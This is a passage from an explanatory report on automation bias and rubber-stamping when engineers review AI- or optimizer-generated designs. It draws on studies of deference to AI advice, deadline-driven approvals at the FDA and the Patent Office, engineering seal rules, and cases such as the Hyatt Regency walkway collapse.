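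The advice could also do harm. One designer who had entered the loads correctly began to doubt them after a question and changed them for the worse. Two others kept their faulty loads even after the assistant pointed out the problem.

The people acting as the assistant could see the designers' screens and knew the task well, so a real AI assistant might not do as well. The failure rate among unaided designers also applies only to people new to the feature. Before the experiment, the researchers tested the task with several mechanical engineers and an experienced user of the feature, and all completed it without help.

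### Comfortable choices and correct ones

In the 2023 experiment, participants' satisfaction with their brackets was a poor indicator of whether the brackets would hold the engine. Two participants were satisfied. One had the only bracket that met the requirements, while the other had edited a generated shape by hand, and the result failed both the structural and the shape checks.

A good display can make a choice easier without making it more likely to be right. The pump engineer could look through 60 well-grouped brackets, compare six and confidently choose one that bends at the first service. To test whether a display improves correctness, researchers would have to include designs with known flaws and count how many participants reject them. Some of those flaws would have to be ones the evaluator misses, because otherwise participants could do well by following its scores.

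Noticing a flaw isn't always enough either. One participant in the 2023 engine study doubted a generated bracket's safety factor of five, saying, "That just seems ridiculous to me," but eventually submitted a bracket that was too weak. Another designer, who had an experienced user on hand to help, saw that a bolt probably wouldn't fit but accepted the bracket anyway, saying, "this is what it gave me, so I don't have a problem with that." This looks like automation bias, since the designer had already seen the evidence against the bracket.

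## When engineers defer to the optimizer's ranking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A ranked list already puts one bracket design first, so an engineer who prefers another has to find a reason to disagree.

### Accepting a wrong output and missing what it left out

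*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that can result when people defer to a system. They may adopt a wrong output without examining it critically (a commission error) or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an omission error).

An engineer who has serviced pumps makes a commission error if they notice that the 240-gram bracket has nothing to resist a sideways pull but approve it because it ranks first. An omission error is missing a problem because the software doesn't flag it. For example, the software might colour overstressed metal red but not check for spanner access. An engineer who looks only for red areas would then miss a bolt that no spanner can reach because it sits behind the pump body, though anyone who rotated the model would see the problem.

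In both examples, the engineer had the contrary evidence or could easily have found it. If nobody on the project knows that technicians pull the hose, approving the bracket is still a mistake, but it results from a missing requirement. A more sceptical engineer with the same information might well have approved the bracket too.

Engineers who set up the study themselves may be especially likely to trust the result. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) describe a "customisation bias", in which people trust an output too much because they mistake it for a reflection of their own knowledge. Someone who spent a day entering loads and constraints for the bracket could easily make this mistake.

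### When following the ranking makes sense

Engineers can't inspect every candidate, and the top-ranked design is often more likely to be good than the others. Relying on the ranking is justified if the engineer trusts it about as much as its record in similar cases warrants. Even then, the engineer will sometimes approve a bad design, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the engineer was biased.

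Whether one more inspection is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the bracket has a serious fault, *d* the probability that the inspection finds the fault if there is one, *L* the hours saved by finding it, and *c* the hours the inspection takes. The inspection pays for itself, on average, if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

As an invented example, suppose that an inspection takes two hours, finds 80 per cent of serious faults, and saves 100 hours of rework and downtime each time it finds one. If *p* is the probability that a design has a serious fault, the inspection saves 80*p* hours on average, so it is worth the two hours when *p* is above 2.5 per cent.

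In an invented set described earlier, one bracket in 1,000 had an arm so thin that the mesh missed it. For a bracket picked at random, *p* is therefore 0.1 per cent and the inspection saves an average of five minutes, so an engineer can sensibly skip it. But if a set contains a faulty bracket, one nearly always ranks first. Larger sets are more likely to contain one, so the top-ranked bracket becomes riskier as the set grows.

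| Candidates | Chance that the top-ranked bracket has the fault | Average hours saved by inspecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | Just over 60% | 50 |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | 80 |

With these figures, the two-hour inspection becomes worthwhile at about 26 candidates.

Even a careful engineer can be misled. Someone who checks 50 of the brackets at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding no thin arms, and might reasonably conclude that the scores are reliable. They are reliable for most of the set, but not for the top-ranked bracket, which the engineer is about to approve.

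### Counting changed judgments

To separate deference from ordinary mistakes, researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone. They can record the person's first judgment, show them the system's output, and count how often they change a correct judgment to match a wrong output. Rosbach and colleagues call each such change an accepted negative consultation.

The resulting rate depends heavily on what the researchers divide by. Suppose an engineer judges 100 brackets alone and then sees their scores, 20 of which are misleading. The engineer had judged 16 of those 20 brackets correctly, but changes four of the 16 judgments to match the scores. The rate is 4 per cent of all brackets, 20 per cent of those with misleading scores, or 25 per cent of those where a misleading score contradicted a correct judgment. The last figure is the best guide to how this engineer responds to a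 wrong score.

Rosbach and colleagues used the first method, asking 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from an AI system. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it correctly placed the image above or below 25 per cent, the minimum for a particular kind of DNA sequencing.

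In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7 per cent, an expert followed the AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert followed it from the wrong side to the right one. These changes did slightly more harm than good, although a difference of nine could be chance. The experts' average error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. AI advice can therefore improve estimates on average without improving pass/fail decisions, such as whether a bracket's stress is within its limit.

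No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency. An expert who judges a borderline image twice might give answers on both sides of the threshold.

The experts judged half of the images in each round with a ten-second countdown. The AI misled them equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. Their errors in these cases averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but the researchers didn't test the difference statistically because there were so few cases. They also note that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from a heavy caseload, not a countdown.

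They did find a statistically significant increase in how far the experts moved towards the AI's estimate. For a first estimate *I*, AI estimate *A* and final estimate *F*, they measured reliance as

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

An expert who first estimates 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 20 per cent and settles on 30 per cent has a reliance of 0.5, because they moved half of the way to the AI's estimate. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

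Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, so a reliance of 0.5 isn't a fault in itself. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although not as far. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

A much larger experiment tested whether people correct fewer errors when a correction takes extra effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with one figure to check. The researchers had prepared these figures to control the errors, but told participants that AI had extracted them.

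Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to enter the correct value for any figure they marked as incorrect. The researchers also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect, and they offered half of the participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10 per cent. They measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with an incorrect figure.

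People who had to enter the right value rejected fewer figures and let more wrong ones through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that people look for mental shortcuts. But the extra work also made people less likely to reject correct figures, so it changed the kinds of mistakes they made more than the number. Overall accuracy was 68 per cent with the requirement and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

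That change could matter a great deal for a bracket, because wrongly approving a bad design can put it into service, while wrongly rejecting a good one may waste a few hours. In many offices, engineers can approve a design with one click but have to write a report and set up another run to reject it. If they respond as Beck's participants did, the extra work of rejecting will lead them to approve more bad brackets.

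The bonus had no clear effect. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were right or wrong, which suggests that a few early errors won't teach people to be careful. Participants with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. This comparison is less certain than the experiment's other findings, because over half of the participants hadn't completed the attitude survey.

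Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions to spot. The missing load on the bracket is closer to this last kind, since an engineer can't find it by comparing the screen with the specification.

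Not all the missed errors can be blamed on automation bias. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so we don't know how many participants would have found the right figures alone. In one table, the suggested figure was correct, but people needed to know the rules to see why, and only 21 per cent of answers were right. Most people wrongly rejected that figure, which looks like confusion about the rules rather than deference to AI.

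### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

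In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, a statistical model predicted switching rates of 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could overturn only a correct one. In the practice rounds, the public got 52 per cent of answers right and the cadets got 77 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice overturned roughly 35 per cent of the public's correct answers and 11 per cent of the cadets'. The gap between the groups may therefore be wider than the gap between the published rates.

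Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may have helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, were better at the task, and took part in 2025, three years after the public, who came from nine countries. Adjusting for practice results and AI background didn't explain the gap. The cadets also made better use of information about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. This description made almost no difference in the public sample.

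The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and it treats this as distrust of AI. That figure is probably misleading, because it appears to include everyone whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change. If the advice was right in half the trials, the figure would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten.

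The experiment tested only commission errors. Participants always received advice before they could revise an answer, so the experiment couldn't show what they would miss if the system gave no advice.

### Experts doing their usual work

Crowd workers and cadets are poor stand-ins for an engineer who is accountable for a design. Ziadeh and Knoche compared experiments on AI assistance and found that automation bias depended a good deal on who took part. Five of the studies that found the bias used crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts but gave them unfamiliar tasks. Three tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks from their own work.

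This is probably because people check more carefully when they understand a task and care about the result. If so, the results from online volunteers probably overstate how often a qualified engineer would defer to a bad ranking. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from comparing a few studies that also differed in other ways. The pathology experiment fits the pattern reasonably well, since experts doing a familiar task deferred sometimes but not often.

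However, engineers reviewing generated brackets may not benefit fully from their experience. They know brackets and pumps, but the shapes are unfamiliar and they may never have examined the evaluator. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that most studies that found automation bias involved predictions about the future, which are harder than judgments about the present. Approving a bracket is partly a prediction that it will survive years of use.

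### What design experiments have tested

Most studies of designers working with AI suggestions have examined whether the designs improve. *When faced with increasing complexity* (Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which students designed drones on HyForm, an online platform, 37 with AI help and 33 alone. The AI assistant searched a database of generated drones for designs similar to the student's current one and suggested some that did better on range, speed, payload or cost. The students tried to meet a series of increasingly difficult targets in two 20-minute sessions.

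Students with AI help designed better drones than students without it at the first three levels of difficulty. The difference was no longer statistically significant at the fourth level, and nobody met the requirements of the fifth. The assisted students also submitted more varied designs. They spent more of their effort evaluating and managing designs and less adjusting component sizes, so they worked partly as reviewers.

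Using the suggestions made sense in this experiment because the platform judged the drones on the same performance measures that the assistant optimized. Song and colleagues didn't include suggestions that scored well but were bad designs, so we can't tell whether the students would have noticed one. They cite an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI hindered design teams, especially the best ones.

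An experiment with a stronger form of guidance had similar limits. In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (2022), Chan, Dudley and colleagues asked 40 novice designers to improve a method for touching distant objects in virtual reality. Half adjusted four settings themselves. The other half tested 40 designs that an optimizer proposed one at a time, then chose from the few that no other tested design beat on both speed and accuracy.

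The optimizer group's designs were more accurate than those of designers who worked alone, with an average overshoot of 1.5 cm compared with 2.2 cm, and speed did not differ significantly. The designers who worked alone tried 6.7 times as many designs, but the optimizer group covered more of the range of possible designs. People adjusting settings by hand can spend a long time on small variations of one idea.

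The optimizer group felt less control over the result and less ownership of it, but they were about as satisfied with their designs and as confident in them as the others. Their confidence was reasonable, because the scores came from people using the designs. An engineer has less reason to be confident in a bracket's scores, because nobody has hung a pump from the bracket or pulled the pump's hose.

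Confidence may also affect how much people defer. Kahn and colleagues draw on a 2022 study by Chong and colleagues of how people's confidence in an AI system and in themselves influences whether they adopt its advice. In the pathology experiment, experts who were more confident working alone relied slightly less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. An engineer's confidence in a top-ranked bracket is therefore poor evidence that the engineer has checked it.

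Neither the drone nor the virtual-reality experiment tested whether designers defer to a wrong ranking. To find out, researchers could ask engineers to judge a set of brackets, show them a ranking with a flawed bracket at the top, and count how many change a correct judgment. A second group would need to judge the brackets twice without a ranking, to measure how often engineers change their minds anyway. The closest evidence from mechanical design so far is a few remarks by participants in the engine bracket studies. The rates for tissue images and aircraft show that deference happens, but a company can't use them to predict how many of its engineers will approve the wrong bracket.

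### Ways to reduce deference

One simple remedy is to have engineers judge designs before they see the ranks. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely more on an AI recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, and forming a view first can lead to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions. This doesn't solve the problem completely, because some participants in the aircraft experiment gave up correct answers they had given moments before receiving the advice, even though the software reminded them of those answers.

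An engineer could open the shortlisted bracket designs in random order and write down any concerns about each one before seeing the software's scores. Doing this for all 20 would take nearly seven hours. Reviewing only the top three, mixed with two lower-ranked brackets, would take an hour and 40 minutes. The written notes would also let the company see when an engineer raised a concern and then dropped it after seeing the rank.

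Hiding the scores permanently would discard useful information. In the invented set of 1,000 brackets with normal errors, the top-ranked one actually saves 46 grams on average, and the students choosing drones did best when they could see the figures. It may be better to show scores later and less precisely. If the typical error is 20 grams, the software could show two brackets as tied when their scores differ by five grams, so an engineer wouldn't need a strong reason to choose the lower-scoring one.

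Software could also withhold only its doubtful outputs, an approach called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which people miss a real problem. Engineers using a bracket tool could make the same error if they took the absence of a warning to mean that a design was safe. The tool would also have to identify its doubtful outputs, and an evaluator with no information about the hose has no basis for flagging the bracket without a rib.

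Explanations have had mixed results. Ziadeh and Knoche found that explanations helped people avoid trusting a model too much in some studies and only added work in others. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was right. In the field experiment on screening described earlier, a written rationale made evaluators more likely to comply with recommendations but didn't help them tell good ones from bad.

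The content of the explanation probably matters. If the software reports that a bracket ranks first because it has the lowest mass, the engineer learns nothing that could change the decision. The explanation would be more useful if it stated what the evaluator calculated, in this case stress under a single downward load of 300 newtons, and listed what the evaluator didn't check. For tasks in which AI highlights parts of an image, Ziadeh and Knoche similarly recommend telling users what the system can find and what it is likely to miss, because tired users may look only at the highlighted parts. The engineer who looked only for red areas made this omission error.

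Some evidence supports prompting people to verify an output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with an output and check it independently. But Beck's experiment shows that a prompt can backfire if only one of the answers requires extra work. An engineer who must justify rejecting the top-ranked bracket should also have to justify approving it, at about the same length.

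A general prompt such as "Are you sure?" gives the engineer nothing specific to check. In the engine bracket study with an assistant, specific questions about servicing led designers to find real problems, although one designer responded to a question by changing loads that were correct. For the pump bracket, the approval form could require the engineer to list every force that acts on the part in use and mark which ones the evaluator included. An engineer can't complete that form from the rank alone, and anyone who lists the pull on the hose will see that the evaluator left it out.

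## Approval under schedule pressure

An engineer needs time to list the forces on the pump bracket. Suppose the approval form arrives on Friday afternoon and the workshop has booked its milling machine for Monday morning. The engineer has no particular reason to think the bracket is bad, and so signs the form without listing the forces.

Rubber-stamping means approving a design without an inspection that could have changed the decision. It can happen because a reviewer faces the consequences of a delay immediately but bears only a small part of the consequences of a missed flaw. It doesn't require bad faith, or even the deference to a ranking described in the previous section.

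### What an inspection costs the reviewer

In the earlier invented example, an inspection takes *c* = 2 hours, finds *d* = 80 per cent of serious faults and avoids a loss of *L* = 100 hours for each one it finds. Inspecting saves the company time on average when *p*, the chance of a serious fault, is above 2.5 per cent.

The reviewer faces different costs. Let *f* be the fraction of the loss that falls on the reviewer, and *b* the cost to the reviewer of making the approval late. The inspection is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

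*p* × *d* × *f* × *L* > *c* + *b*.

Suppose half of all faults appear so late that nobody traces them to the approval, and that four people share the blame for the rest equally. Then *f* is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Suppose also that explaining a missed deadline is as unpleasant for the reviewer as four hours of extra work. The table is for a bracket with a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault.

| | Company | Reviewer, no deadline | Reviewer, inspection would miss the deadline |
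|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of inspecting | 2 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Expected loss avoided | 8 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Chance of a fault at which inspecting pays | 2.5% | 20% | 60% |

The company would want this inspection, but the reviewer loses by doing it, even without a deadline. A conscientious engineer may do it anyway, but the company is then relying on that engineer to act against their own interests every time.

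Delays can be expensive for the company too. If it loses four hours of production because a bracket is late, its threshold rises from 2.5 to 7.5 per cent, and skipping some inspections makes sense. The company's threshold is still far below the reviewer's 60 per cent.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the same imbalance in government agencies. A missed deadline is easy to see and can quickly lead to budget cuts, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear.

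In *The Downside of Deadlines*, Carpenter and Grimmer (2009) build a mathematical model of a regulator who gathers evidence about a product's quality and dangers and chooses when to approve it. Adding a bonus for meeting a deadline makes the regulator approve more products that should have failed, and these errors can grow exponentially with the size of the bonus. The model assumes the regulator is perfectly rational and cares about approving good products, so the result does not depend on laziness.

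### When nothing goes wrong

A run of approvals without complaints also makes the next inspection seem less valuable. Suppose the engineer initially thinks that one bracket in ten has a serious fault, and believes this about as firmly as if the estimate came from ten past brackets. After *n* approvals with no reported fault, a standard Bayesian estimate of the fault rate is 1/(10 + *n*). After 30 approvals it is 2.5 per cent, the point at which the inspection stops being worthwhile even for the company.

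That estimate assumes that all 30 brackets were sound because no faults have been reported. If only one fault in five would have shown up by now, the estimate falls only to about 6.5 per cent, and the company should still want the inspection. An engineer who forgets how slowly faults appear will therefore stop inspecting too early. This calculation assumes a reasonable reviewer and doesn't show how quickly real engineers become less cautious.

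### What a seal means

In the United States, a licensed engineer signs certain documents and marks them with a personal seal. To prevent rubber-stamping, a professional rule requires the engineer to have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which means that they controlled it and know enough to defend it.

In California, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 16 § 404.1* requires the engineer to review and approve engineering decisions before anyone carries them out, and to be capable of answering questions from other licensed engineers. Rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature list the "mere assumption" of responsibility for work, without control of it, as misconduct. An engineer in Wisconsin can therefore break the rules by sealing someone else's design without having controlled the work, even if the design is good.

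Alabama's rule, as reproduced in a survey by the law firm Baker Donelson, lets an engineer seal documents that another licensed professional prepared if the engineer has reviewed them in enough depth to take responsibility for them. Generative design software has no licence, so this provision doesn't clearly cover its output.

Boards have begun to apply these rules to AI. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors tells engineers to oversee all data inputs and supervise both work in progress and the final product. Engineers must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

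For the pump bracket, overseeing the inputs includes checking the load list, where an engineer could notice that the pull on the hose is missing. The reproduction requirement is harder to interpret. An engineer can recalculate the stress in one finished bracket with ordinary software, but can't repeat by hand the search that produced it. The guidelines don't define AI, so it is unclear whether they cover an optimizer that uses finite element analysis but no learned model.

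NCEES (2025), the national council of US licensing boards, adopted a position statement on AI that makes licensed professionals responsible for AI-generated outputs. It calls for independent checks before anyone uses the outputs and for documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to engineers in the state and told them in an accompanying letter that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026).

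PEGNL, which regulates engineers in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, notes that its members already use AI tools in their practice. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) supports "confident" as well as responsible use.

In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Zana Raybon, executive director of Florida's engineering board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. Raybon answers that under Florida law only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for the work. This answer establishes who is liable, but not how much inspection is enough. Neither North Carolina's guidelines nor the NCEES statement sets a minimum inspection time or limits how many designs one engineer may seal.

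Personal responsibility does change what the reviewer stands to lose. If the seal raises *f* from 1/8 to 1/2, the threshold falls from 20 to 5 per cent without a deadline, and from 60 to 15 per cent when the inspection would make the approval late. But many states exempt engineers who design products for their own employer, so a manufacturer may be able to issue the pump bracket without anyone's seal.

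### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Making an engineer responsible doesn't help if they think someone else has done the calculation. On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd. The National Bureau of Standards investigated and counted 113 dead and 186 injured. The Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* gives a later toll of 114 dead and more than 200 injured.

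In the original design, long steel rods hung from the roof and passed through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway. Each walkway rested on its own nuts, so the fourth-floor connection carried only the fourth-floor walkway. The revised design used two sets of shorter rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor beams. The rods carried no more than before, but the fourth-floor connection now held up both walkways, which roughly doubled its load.

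NBS concluded that even the original connection would have had only about 60 per cent of the strength expected under the city's building code. Doubling the load would leave it with about 30 per cent. After the change, according to NBS, the walkways could hold little more than their own weight. The final report, now published by the bureau's successor, NIST, names both the inadequate original connection and the change as causes.

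The change appeared on the shop drawings, the detailed drawings that the steel fabricator makes from the engineer's design. The engineering firm received 42 of them on 16 February 1979 and returned them ten days later with its review stamp. The two companies later disputed what they had agreed by telephone. The person who drew the connection assumed the engineers had already designed it, but the engineers apparently treated it as the fabricator's work.

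One calculation would have exposed the problem in both the original and the revised connection, but nobody believed that calculation was theirs to do, so the ten days alone don't explain why the problem was missed. According to a summary by BTW Media, the causes included ambiguous delegation and a missing calculation, and Missouri's disciplinary record placed structural responsibility on the engineering firm.

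The flaw was discovered nearly 29 months after the firm stamped the drawings. The hotel had been open for about a year by then, and the walkways had stood all that time without being strong enough to hold a crowd, so a year of use did not show that the connection was sound.

The same confusion could easily happen with a generated bracket. The analyst assumes that the design engineer entered every load, the design engineer assumes that the analyst would notice a missing one, and both see a stress report marked "pass". An approval form that names the person responsible for the load list would help more than a form with four signatures.

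### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, faulty readings from one sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf.

During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail further. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Information about the function was scattered among different documents and groups. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work.

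The pressure on those employees and the FAA's lack of information are separate problems that need different remedies. For the bracket, two more hours would help an engineer who knows how technicians service the pump but hasn't had time to think about it. An engineer who has never heard about the hose and has no way to find out needs to talk to a technician instead.

More review time may not help with a conflict of interest. If an engineer's bonus depends on releasing a bracket this month, the engineer may have enough time and information to inspect it and still prefer not to. The company would have to change the bonus or assign the approval to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the release.

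The causes often occur together, and case studies can't show how much each one contributes. To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers need to compare many similar decisions by reviewers who had different amounts of time.

### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examination is a closely similar case. A US patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours reading an application, searching for earlier inventions and deciding whether the new one qualifies. The Patent Office cuts the time it allows per application by roughly 10 to 15 per cent each time an examiner is promoted to a higher pay grade.

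In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to study what happens when the same examiner has less time. They matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, to about 9,000 examiners. The Patent Office generally assigns applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners shouldn't have received systematically easier ones.

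| Field | Hours per application at the junior grade GS-7 | Hours at the senior grade GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Compound tools | 19.7 | 10.2 |
| Artificial intelligence | 45.1 | 23.4 |

Frakes and Wasserman found that as patent examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14, and their time per application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted increased by 10 to 19 percentage points. The lower figure comes from a model that also accounts for years of experience. Across the whole sample, examiners granted 68 per cent of applications. Examiners with less time did less searching of their own and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier inventions.

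The extra patents that examiners granted after promotion appear to have been weaker on average. The researchers looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. After an examiner's promotion, the patents that examiner granted were less likely to be granted in those offices too. This is evidence against the explanation that senior examiners grant more patents because they are better at recognising good applications, though it doesn't prove that any particular patent was invalid.

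Promotions change supervision and pay as well as time. The last two promotions let examiners sign off work with less supervision, but grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which left supervision unchanged. Pay rises within a grade didn't have the same effect. Wasserman told the US Senate that the Patent Office relies on fees it collects only if it grants a patent, which gives it a reason to grant more when money is short. That incentive is unlikely to explain the jumps in grant rates, because it applies to the whole office and doesn't suddenly increase when one examiner moves up a grade.

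Grant rates rose by about 8 percentage points between an examiner's first two years and the next two, held steady through the fifth year, and then fell, returning to their starting level by 14 years. This pattern differs from the steady rise we might expect from the simple model of uneventful approvals, in which reviewers become careless with experience. Examiners may have learned to write better rejections but then had less time to write them after a promotion.

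This is strong evidence that cutting review time can change what experienced professionals approve. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over to brackets, mainly because patent examiners and engineers have opposite defaults when time runs out. US law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who can't explain what is wrong with it must grant it. An engineer in responsible charge is supposed to withhold the seal until satisfied. If a company actually follows that rule, less review time should delay brackets rather than let bad ones through. A company that lets engineers approve with one click but makes them write a report to reject has in effect adopted the patent rule.

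Critics of the patent research also question how much scrutiny is affordable. One, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), called it irrational to expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000. The point about perfection is fair, but the findings concern the effect of having less time to review, and a 20-minute bracket review is already much shorter than the shortest allowance in the table.

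### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has agreed to decide on new drugs by set deadlines. The deadline was originally 12 months for most drugs and later ten, with six months for high-priority ones. The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

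The deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues analysed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After the law, a high-priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the law, approval was less likely in month six than in month four or month eight. We would expect this pattern from the reviewer's cost table, because the threshold drops back once the deadline has passed.

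Researchers disagree much more about whether the rush made drugs less safe. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted a drug as having such a problem if it left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

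The FDA disputed the figures immediately. Its drug evaluation director, Janet Woodcock, said the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported another official's statement that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline. If so, drugs approved at other times would have been an unusual comparison group.

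Carpenter corrected the study that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the original and corrected figures.

| Version | Safety problems among drugs approved near the deadline | Safety problems among other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. The revised percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so misclassifying a few drugs can change the ratio substantially. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, and said the FDA's records were also missing many.

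In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues published a new analysis of 337 drugs. It adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers suggested that reviewers close to a deadline might give too little attention to warning labels and risk management plans.

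Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli (the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study) rejected that analysis too in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said that the data contained clear errors, that the model left out obvious explanations, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they corrected both. A drug that is hard to evaluate may take longer to review and also cause more problems later, even if nobody rushes.

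Evidence from less formal deadlines supports Carpenter's side. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that about 20 per cent of drug approvals came in a surge before the December holidays, compared with the 8 per cent or so expected in each month if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse outcomes, which the researchers attribute to regulators reviewing less strictly as they rushed to finish pending work. The objection about hard cases applies less here because the holidays are unrelated to how difficult a drug is to review, although companies might still time some applications around them.

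Approvals probably pile up in engineering too, since design offices have release dates and managers notice when a team misses one. The safety figures apply less well to engineering, because drug reviewers spend months on each application with a large staff and trial data from patients, while engineers may approve the pump bracket before a pump has been mounted on it.

A company can look for the same pattern in its own records by plotting approvals against the days left before each project deadline. If reviewers approve many brackets in the last two days, the company can check whether those brackets later needed repair or redesign more often than brackets approved earlier. It should compare brackets of similar difficulty, because the hardest ones tend to reach the reviewer last.

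## Whether review quality falls as volume rises

Patent examiners granted more applications when they had less time for each one. Engineers with more designs to review and no extra hours might also become more lenient, or they might inspect some designs as carefully as before and skip the rest. To find out whether its reviews have got worse, a company needs to know how many designs its engineers inspect, how thoroughly, and what share of the flaws they find.

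### Coverage, depth and detection

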